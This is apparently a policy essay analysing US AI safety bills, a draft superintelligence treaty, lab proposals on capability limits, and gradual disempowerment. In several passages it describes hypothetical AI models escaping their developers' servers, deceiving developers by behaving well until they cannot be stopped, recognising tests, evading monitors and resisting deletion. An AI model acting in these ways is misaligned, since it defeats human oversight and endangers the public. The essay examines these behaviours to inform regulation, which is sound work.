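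That asymmetry would matter a great deal in a case about extinction. Blocking a model harms the developer in ways it can document, such as lost revenue and disappointed customers. The benefit of blocking it may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone, which no witness can demonstrate. A judge would presumably still consider that benefit, since the department would have to prove the risk to get an order. But the developer's lawyers could quote a statute that lists only one side of the balance.

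Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected instead to the draft's treatment of evaluators, who would need no licence and could certify themselves. He expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim nevertheless thinks the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic presented the draft as a legislative version of policies it already advocated. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. According to Hashim, he did not specifically promise to drop the imminence requirement,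 which the FRONTIER Act also contains.

### The last chance to prevent an irreversible harm

An imminence requirement works well when harm can still be prevented shortly before it would occur. If a dam is about to burst, for example, officials can still evacuate the valley. With AI, the last opportunity to prevent harm may come much earlier.

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that could help terrorists design a pathogen, which they would need 18 months to make and release. An order to the company before publication would prevent the disaster, but once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and no order to the company will get the copies back. If the law treats a harm as imminent only when it is less than three months away, the government can't act until about 15 months after publication.

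More generally, let t_L be the last time at which an order would work, t_H the time of the harm, and w the length of time before a harm during which the law considers it imminent. The power is useful only if

w ≥ t_H − t_L

In the example, w is three months and the gap on the right is 18.

The same problem arises with reversible harms, but a late order still does some good. If a model is helping criminals to empty bank accounts, stopping it halfway saves half the accounts, and courts can order compensation for the other victims. A late order achieves nothing after a release that leads to extinction, or after a takeover that nobody can reverse, and there is no later remedy.

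When an AI system escapes, this problem plays out in hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order from the Secretary binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. The order can make the company shut down its own servers, but it cannot stop a copy running elsewhere, because the copy is not a person the order can bind. To be useful, an order has to come before the escape, but at that point the company may have good test results and no sign of immediate danger.

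Waiting until a danger is imminent might still be reasonable if warning signs always grew clearer as it approached. A model that deceived its developer would make clear warnings less likely, because it would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

### The case for requiring imminence

Without an imminence requirement, the Secretary could stop almost any powerful model. A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, and it is not hard to imagine a plausible way for a capable model to eventually contribute to 51 injuries. Forecasts also become less reliable over longer periods. RAND's experts could not estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe over 30 years, so an official who claimed to know that a particular model would cause one a decade from now would deserve some scepticism.

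The power is also open to political abuse. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, and may have friends and enemies among AI companies. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft as a company that a "capricious executive branch" had already targeted. Besides harming companies commercially, such abuse could raise the risk of permanent disempowerment. A government that could halt every developer except a favoured one might end up controlling the most powerful AI, and a small group with an obedient model could use it to seize power permanently.

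Mistaken orders also cause harm. If a medical model would save 100,000 lives a year, suspending it for 90 days could lead to about 25,000 deaths that it would have prevented.

Some lawyers have tried to solve the timing problem by reading "imminent" more broadly. In a 2012 speech on the killing of terrorism suspects abroad, US Attorney General Eric Holder argued that whether a threat is imminent depends partly on the window of opportunity to act and the harm that missing it would cause. The same reading applied to AI would let the Secretary act before a dangerous model's weights became public. Critics replied that under Holder's reading "imminent" no longer limited the government very much, and that would also be true for AI.

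Procedural limits may be a better protection against abuse. The FRONTIER Act already requires written reasons, a hearing at which the government bears the burden of proof, and notice to Congress, and its orders expire. With these limits in place, Congress could replace imminence with a requirement that waiting would probably remove the last practical chance to prevent an irreversible harm. That standard would still be demanding, since the Secretary would have to explain why an order six months later would be too late. However, a developer can bring only constitutional claims in court against a provisional order until a final order follows, so a Secretary acting in bad faith could stop a company's work for about six weeks.

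### Licensing under the MONITOR Act

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get the government's approval before releasing one, so officials would not have to wait for a danger to become imminent before acting. In the case of the published weights, officials would decide before release, the last point at which their decision could still help. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act, and states could keep stronger laws.

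Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and promised oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had heard about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

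Hashim and colleagues explain when a company would need approval, but not which risks would justify refusing it. The grounds for refusal matter at least as much as the timing for existential risk. If a regulator could refuse a licence only for a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, it might have to approve a model that could take over a government without hurting anyone. If developers instead had to show that people would still be able to correct or shut down the model, the regulator would probably refuse it. A general standard such as "unreasonable risk to the public" would cover both extinction and disempowerment, but a company that lost its licence could argue in court that Congress mentioned neither.

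Licensing also shifts the burden of uncertainty to developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must make at least a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping it, so a model with poorly understood risks can stay on the market. A licensing regulator that cannot tell whether a model is safe can withhold approval, unless the statute requires it to approve every application that it cannot prove dangerous. This favours caution where a mistake would be irreversible, but it also delays many models that would have been harmless.

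Approval before release may come too late for a model that is dangerous inside the company. A rule that covered only release would not have required a licence for the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers cover development and internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from the same week as Schiff's bill, would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

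## Proposals that regulate capability and human oversight instead of harm

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers depend on an official's forecast of harm, and so does the duty to assess risks under SB 53. Some newer proposals would instead limit what AI systems can do, how fast they improve, or how much they may do without human oversight. A company could break such a rule before its model had hurt anyone, and a regulator would not have to predict casualties to enforce it.

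### Why a ban on extinction would apply too late

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post by a lawyer called Katalina on the forum LessWrong, argues that the simplest law against existential risk, a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction, would fail. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) According to the post, a law that defines the forbidden system only by its final outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, and after an extinction nobody is left to enforce it.

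As a matter of logic this goes too far, because "could cause extinction" describes a risk, and the law often punishes people for creating risks. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence. But the police don't have to prove that the driver would probably have killed someone, because they can measure the alcohol in the driver's blood. A regulator enforcing a ban on extinction-causing AI would have no such measurement. It would have to prove a forecast that RAND's experts were unwilling to make, against a company with a strong reason to dispute it. The ban would therefore probably apply too late in practice, even though nothing in its wording requires that.

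The post proposes banning the capabilities that make extinction possible. Its illustrative examples are an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and systematically deceive people. Other laws already work this way. EU data protection law allows fines for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data, and US export controls penalize supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

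### Choosing the right precursor

The post's main model is nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The analogy has two weaknesses. First, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8-kilogram figure to plan inspections, not to limit ownership, and Japan legally holds tonnes of plutonium under inspection. Second, the figure is based on physics, since a country could make a bomb with about that much plutonium. There is no comparable theory of how much computing power, or which test score, produces a system that could take over a government.

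Without such a theory, it is easy to choose the wrong precursor. A reader commenting on the Substack version, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, described a proposal to ban training any model that has more than a trillion parameters, uses more than 10^25 operations, or is expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-4 passed that score in 2023 and did not endanger humanity. The reader conceded that the limits might be far too strict, or too loose if better methods let people train superintelligence on a desktop computer.

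With a precise threshold, companies also know exactly how close to it they can go. The post compares this to multinationals that legally avoid most of their tax, and argues that an AI ban must not be "80% avoided". It still recommends precise thresholds, with penalties severe enough to deter companies from gaming them. A reader in Tokyo suggested vaguer ones. The reader wrote that Japan's tax authority keeps its limits somewhat vague, punishes companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and publishes detailed answers to companies' questions. Such a system needs an honest and competent authority, and American courts might not accept it where the penalties are severe.

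### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act combines measurable limits with a vaguer standard. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. The draft would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Hashim and colleagues quote its central clauses, which would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the inputs they use to build frontier models, or "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

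None of these phrases mentions deaths or damage. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Such a ban would block one route to permanent disempowerment before anyone has been hurt, and so before a casualty threshold could be met. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act mentions the same danger, but may still apply the casualty threshold to it.

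A limit on growth delays a given level of capability without forbidding it. Suppose the best model scores 150 on an index of capability, and a model would need 200 to take over a government. If scores would otherwise rise by 25 points a year, a limit of ten points a year would delay that model from two years away to five. The three extra years reduce the risk only if people use them to improve their methods of control. To stop the model at 200, CAISI would need its other powers, such as the safety standards that the draft would let the government set.

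Inputs are the easiest of the three to check, at least for computing power, because a company can log every chip it uses. Human oversight is much harder to check. If AI agents propose 2,000 changes to a training program in a day and one engineer approves them all in an eight-hour shift, a person has technically overseen every change but given each one only about 14 seconds of attention. CAISI would have to decide whether "meaningful" oversight requires the engineer to understand the changes, or to have a realistic chance of rejecting them.

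Some of the measurements already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. These correspond quite closely to the draft's concerns, but the company is measuring itself. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Government evaluators working inside the company, as the draft proposes, would presumably be in a stronger position. They might still struggle to interpret what they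 saw, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

The tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raised a similar problem with an earlier OpenAI proposal that would also have relied on CAISI. Khan pointed out that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measurements, so a duty to monitor them cannot bind anyone until such measurements exist. Khan also worried that a regulator that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. Public consultation on each change would help, but it takes time.

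A more immediate weakness is that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government would rely mainly on an emergency power to halt models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes it as a power for "a serious and immediate danger". If the final text keeps the word "immediate", the power will have the same problem with irreversible harms as the FRONTIER Act's imminence requirement. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability could make companies more careful, but nobody could collect compensation after human extinction.

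The oversight clause would do little to stop people from using an obedient model to take over, because they would be overseeing the model themselves. CAISI could slow the development of models capable of helping them, but only if it anticipated the danger.

### The AI Threat Prevention Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which Hamza Chaudhry published in December 2026, proposes a federal law that would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers. The law would also ban "the most dangerous ones outright". The institute is concerned that AI can enable cyberattacks, could help people build chemical and biological weapons, and consistently evades human controls.

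The existential outcomes such a ban would prevent depend on how regulators measure danger. Suppose one model can help a terrorist make a pathogen that would kill 100,000 people, while another is useless for making weapons but can copy itself to outside servers and resist deletion. A regulator that ranked models by expected deaths would ban the first and might well approve the second, although the second is closer to permanent disempowerment. The institute's third concern suggests that evading control should count as a danger in itself. If testers could fail a model for that alone, the ban could prevent a bloodless takeover that SB 53's definition would not cover.

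Independent testers would have to show that a model doesn't evade control, and passing a test is limited evidence of that. If a model has the same probability p of escaping in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no escapes is

(1 − p)^n

After 100 trials without an escape, the probability of escape per trial could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million such trials. Even then, the result would provide little evidence about a model that could recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Testers can partly get around this by instructing a model to escape and examining what it is able to do, which is one reason for basing a ban on capability.

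The proposal would require testing before a model is used as well as before it is deployed, so it would cover internal models like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The MONITOR Act's licensing might miss such models. Both measures might miss a system that became dangerous during training.

Other bills would ban superintelligence by name instead of ranking models by danger. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes proposals in the United States and the United Kingdom. A later bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). These bans also need a definition of superintelligence. A ban that used the definition in S. 2938, which includes systems that only match human performance, could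 cover systems well below what most people mean by the term.

### A treaty on superintelligence

A national ban would not stop a company in another country. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would mainly restrict computing power. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. To verify compliance, they would track AI chips and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in facilities open to monitoring.

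The upper limit is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, so companies could not train anything on the scale of today's leading systems, though they could keep using the models they already have. If everyone complied and the limit was low enough, the treaty would prevent a future superintelligence from causing extinction or disempowerment, and inspectors would not need to know which it would have caused. The treaty would also stop anyone from using superintelligence to seize power. It would not prevent a terrorist from making a pathogen with help from an existing model.

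Computing power can be measured before training starts, but the amount needed for a given capability changes. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, 10^24 operations will achieve in just over four years what takes 10^26 today. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban follows from the reasoning behind the computing limit, but it is much harder to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, without the electricity use that lets inspectors find a data centre.

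### Limits relative to people

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to keep building more capable AI, but within limits that the leading companies agree on. Their statement of November 30, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, centres on human control and sets out two principles. The first, quoted in Downes (2026), calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

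This proposal addresses disempowerment more directly than any of the bills. Altman and Brockman write that they would prefer having no superintelligence at all to one whose creation "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". They also argue that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Carlsmith's argument about disempowerment starts from AI systems with faulty objectives, but a limit on the gap between AI and people could apply even if developers had got the objectives right.

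Limiting AI or making people more capable can narrow the gap. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Altman's statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow". If better education or tools made people more capable, a more capable AI might be acceptable. But if the tools are AI systems, people may look more capable while depending on the systems they are supposed to control.

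The proposal does not yet include numbers or enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The statement does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, which hurt its competitive position. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

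### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

For a yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". If a model reads N words and gives the i-th word probability p_i before seeing it, its loss and perplexity are

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

perplexity = e^L

Models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures and proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements.

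Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

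Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The figures below show how much this omission matters. They come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
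| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the capability index.

Kaplan also objects that companies subject to a limit could change their loss figures by adjusting how they organize training or format the evaluation. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count and which could be more dangerous. (Rewarding results can teach a model to get them in ways its developers never intended.) Each lab measures loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable between labs. A single number could not serve as a common limit unless the labs first agreed on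 a common test.

Using perplexity to compare AI with people has another problem. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. By this measure, AI systems that could not have taken power from anyone overtook humans years ago. Someone would still have to decide which level of perplexity corresponds to a dangerous advantage.

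Kaplan wants to measure a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research, instead of relying on a single measure. Pachocki also allowed for measurements besides loss, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Kaplan's second and third measures seem closer to what matters for permanent disempowerment. A model that reliably deceived its monitors would be more worrying than one that was better at mathematics but easy to switch off.

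### Restricting harmless systems

Any rule based on capability will restrict some systems that would never have hurt anyone. Suppose developers build 1,000 powerful models, only one of which could cause an existential catastrophe. If a test catches the dangerous model 99% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 51 models, 50 of them harmless.

The usual reply is that suspending harmless models by mistake is justified if releasing a dangerous one would be bad enough. If each of the 50 harmless models would save 100,000 lives a year, suspending them all for 90 days would result in about 1.25 million more deaths. If only the eight billion people alive now are counted, the suspension would be worthwhile if the dangerous model had more than about a one-in-6,400 chance of killing everyone. Keeping the harmless models off the market for ten years would result in 50 million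 more deaths, so the chance would have to be more than one in 160. The argument supports temporary limits much better than permanent ones, and it weakens if the test is less accurate or the dangerous model doesn't exist.

Another reply is to set the threshold high. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as The Decoder reported. They wanted to reserve strong public oversight for the most powerful systems of OpenAI and its competitors. A high threshold spares most companies, but it depends on regulators knowing roughly where the danger begins. It also doesn't help a small company that reaches the threshold. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup meets just as it tries to join the leading developers. Whether the startup can afford them depends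 on who pays for the tests.

A limit that lasted forever could itself be an existential catastrophe if it caused the permanent halt in progress that Bostrom calls plateauing. MIRI's draft opposes only the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and OpenAI's limits would loosen over time, but Sanders's ban would be permanent. Even so, a later Congress could repeal it, and countries can usually withdraw from a treaty. The loss would be irreversible only if whoever enforced the limits could no longer be removed.

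## Gradual disempowerment as a test of the definitions

Proposals to limit AI capabilities assume that some systems are too dangerous to build or release. In gradual disempowerment, people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if every model passed its tests and did what its users asked. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a hard case for any legal definition of catastrophe.

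### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the best-known account, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more, though it is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

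In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

States depend on people too. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens needs them to be productive, and human soldiers and police can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. AI companies' profits might support a government in the same way, and automated surveillance might make protest less effective.

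Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, a harmful idea can spread without healthy people to pass it on.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can make each other worse just as easily as they can keep each other in check. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that let it replace more. Attempts to fix one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens then rely for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

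The loss might become permanent because people also lose the means to reverse it. Strikes don't work if nobody needs the strikers. A company or country that returns to slower human decisions falls behind its rivals. Skills disappear as young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, after which nobody can effectively contest their decisions.

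Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, land and energy, and a casualty threshold might eventually apply. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence approaches zero. Economic statistics could look excellent throughout, even as humanity lost the ability to direct most of its resources.

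### Small harms that add up

Gradual causes can also end in a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040 after years of manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

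SB 53's definition could cover that cyberattack if a frontier model carried it out without human oversight, because the damage would far exceed a billion dollars. But the definition would treat it like an attack on a healthy society, even though the years of decline before it largely determined whether people could recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies worldwide. Covid is an awkward example, though, because the world recovered from it.

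Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument in three steps. AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact so that the total is much greater than their sum, and the total causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. For two harms A and B, the interaction step is

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

where H is the amount of harm. The main reason is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, and repeated emergencies can exhaust it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and rich people who can buy protection have less reason to act.

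A developer that assesses risks one at a time could miss these interactions. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cause $600 million in damage, and AI-driven fraud at a bank $300 million. If they happened together and overwhelmed the authorities, the damage might reach $2 billion. Neither would meet SB 53's damage threshold alone, and the combination would meet it only if a court treated them as a single incident.

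Bales describes several outcomes, including "systemic control loss", in which AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society and no human is in control. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, and sets aside the ways AI might reduce the same harms. The argument therefore offers little help in estimating probabilities.

### Could voters, owners and courts correct course?

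In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralized, with many human owners, and sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude against people. But the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe works through competition, and would work even if no AI system ever cooperated with another.

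Cowen's question is harder to dismiss. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly 1,800 US policy questions and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little influence independent of affluent people and organized interests. If they are right, ordinary voters have less influence to lose than the theory suggests. But affluent people and lobbyists are also human, and they still need other people to work for them.

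Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risks, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if people stop earning wages, some will still own companies and AI systems, and AI advisers can invest for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax more than half of it. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would want to keep their power and are few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, despite AI reliably doing what people want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

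Ownership and office do not always bring control, though. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong initial position. But kings lost much of their power through wars and revolutions, which were neither gradual nor unnoticed.

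Even if Davidson is right, the result would be a problem for the law, because most of humanity loses its influence over the future if a few hundred people keep control and everyone else loses it for good. Davidson's better argument for waiting is that a slow problem leaves people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. This depends on people keeping the means to respond, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

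In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Professionals displaced by AI may be better at organizing than weavers were. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably follow different paths.

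This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. But Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and resistance would probably work best early, while employers and governments still need people and few have suffered much.

Courts can help only if someone brings a case. A case usually requires an injured claimant, a defendant and a rule the defendant has broken, and gradual disempowerment might provide none of these.

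### Fifteen lawful years

Suppose that the following happens in the United States, and much the same happens in Europe.

In 2027, banks and insurers let AI agents approve loans and claims. The agents are faster and make fewer mistakes, so companies that keep human staff lose customers. By 2030, universities are closing accounting courses because few students apply. Legislative staff use AI to draft bills thousands of pages long, and legislators vote after reading AI summaries.

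By 2033, labour's share of national income has fallen from about 60% to 35%. Congress taxes AI companies and pays every adult a dividend, which leaves most households better off than before. Pension funds let AI agents vote their shares, and savers can overrule the agents but rarely do. Government departments stop replacing officials who retire, and by 2037 AI systems decide most benefit claims and tax audits. Anyone can appeal to a human judge, who reads an AI summary of the case and nearly always upholds the decision.

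In 2039, a party wins an election by promising to put people back in charge of government. It discovers that nobody knows how to run the departments without AI, and that trying would cut the dividend by a third, so it drops the plan. In 2042, the government halves the dividend to pay for data centres. Four-fifths of voters object, but they have no jobs to strike from, they pay little tax, and both main parties follow the same AI advice.

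The smaller dividend still covers everyone's needs. Elections are free, the courts are open, and the economy is three times as large as in 2027. Every AI system has done what its lawful operator asked, and no step has killed anyone. In this scenario, no later government regains control.

| Definition | Incident | Casualties or property damage | Responsible developer | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
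| SB 53 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| S. 2938, erosion clause | Doubtful | Not required | Not required, but the incident must relate to a particular AI system | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Not required | Not required | Hard to identify | Doubtful |

Removing SB 53's single-incident requirement would not be enough for the statute to cover this scenario. A court could add up the effects of all fifteen years and still find no deaths, injuries or property damage, since wages that people might have earned are unlikely to count as property. The models also did none of the things the statute lists, such as committing a crime or evading control.

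Causation is a separate obstacle. If one developer had withdrawn its models in 2030, its customers would have switched to a competitor and the outcome would have been the same. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where a woman could not tell which company had made the drug that allegedly injured her. The court allowed her to seek damages from manufacturers according to their market shares. Courts could divide responsibility among AI developers in the same way, but the plaintiff in *Sindell* had a physical injury, unlike the people in this scenario.

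The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition. Its broader duty to report a loss of control would not apply, because the operators control every system. The Act's balancing test might accelerate disempowerment, since each new model increases economic growth and poses no catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would also cover the automation of federal departments.

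S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill, comes closer, because the fall in labour income is plausibly a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets. However, the bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", and testing one model would reveal little about what thousands of companies and departments will do with many models. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress passed a similar law in 2027 and didn't renew it, the testing would stop in 2034, when most households were still better off and the danger was easy to dismiss.

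Under the EU AI Act, the loss would probably count as a negative effect on "the society as a whole", but it would be hard to say whose model posed the risk. Every provider could truthfully report that people can direct, modify and shut down its model, so the Code of Practice's description of loss of control would not apply. By 2037, cheap older models, which the Act's definition may not cover, might be deciding the benefit claims. The Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk uses, including some in recruitment and the courts, but a judge who reads an AI summary might satisfy that requirement.

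### Measuring human influence

A legal test for gradual disempowerment would have to measure something other than damage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. A statute could require a public inquiry if, for example, labour's share of income fell below 40%. But such figures are only indirect evidence of disempowerment. Norway is still a democracy even though much of its public revenue comes from oil and gas, so a state can depend less on its taxpayers without ignoring them.

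A more direct measure would compare how often governments adopt popular and unpopular proposals:

R = P(adopted | majority in favour) − P(adopted | majority against)

If a government adopts 45% of the proposals that most people support and 25% of those they oppose, R is 20 percentage points. If both rates become 30%, R is zero and public opinion makes no difference. The measure would probably detect the later years of the scenario, but it could be badly misleading. If AI-generated media persuaded most people to support whatever the government was about to do and oppose whatever it was about to reject, R would rise to 100 points while people were losing their influence.

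It may be easier to test whether an institution can still change course. A law could require each government department, court and large bank to show every two years that the people legally in charge could withdraw its main AI systems and keep essential services running for 60 days. Large American banks already have to submit plans for winding themselves up in an orderly way. The departments in the scenario would probably have failed this test well before 2039, while there were still retired officials who could train successors. The exercise would be expensive, and passing it would not show that people would ever choose to reverse the change.

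### Grading loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, have tried to build permanence into a graded definition of loss of control. They note that existing definitions differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", but the EU's Code of Practice has no such condition. A coding agent that deletes a company's database against instructions could therefore count as loss of control under the Code but not under the report.

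Their scale has two dimensions, severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the highest possible severity, as in human extinction.

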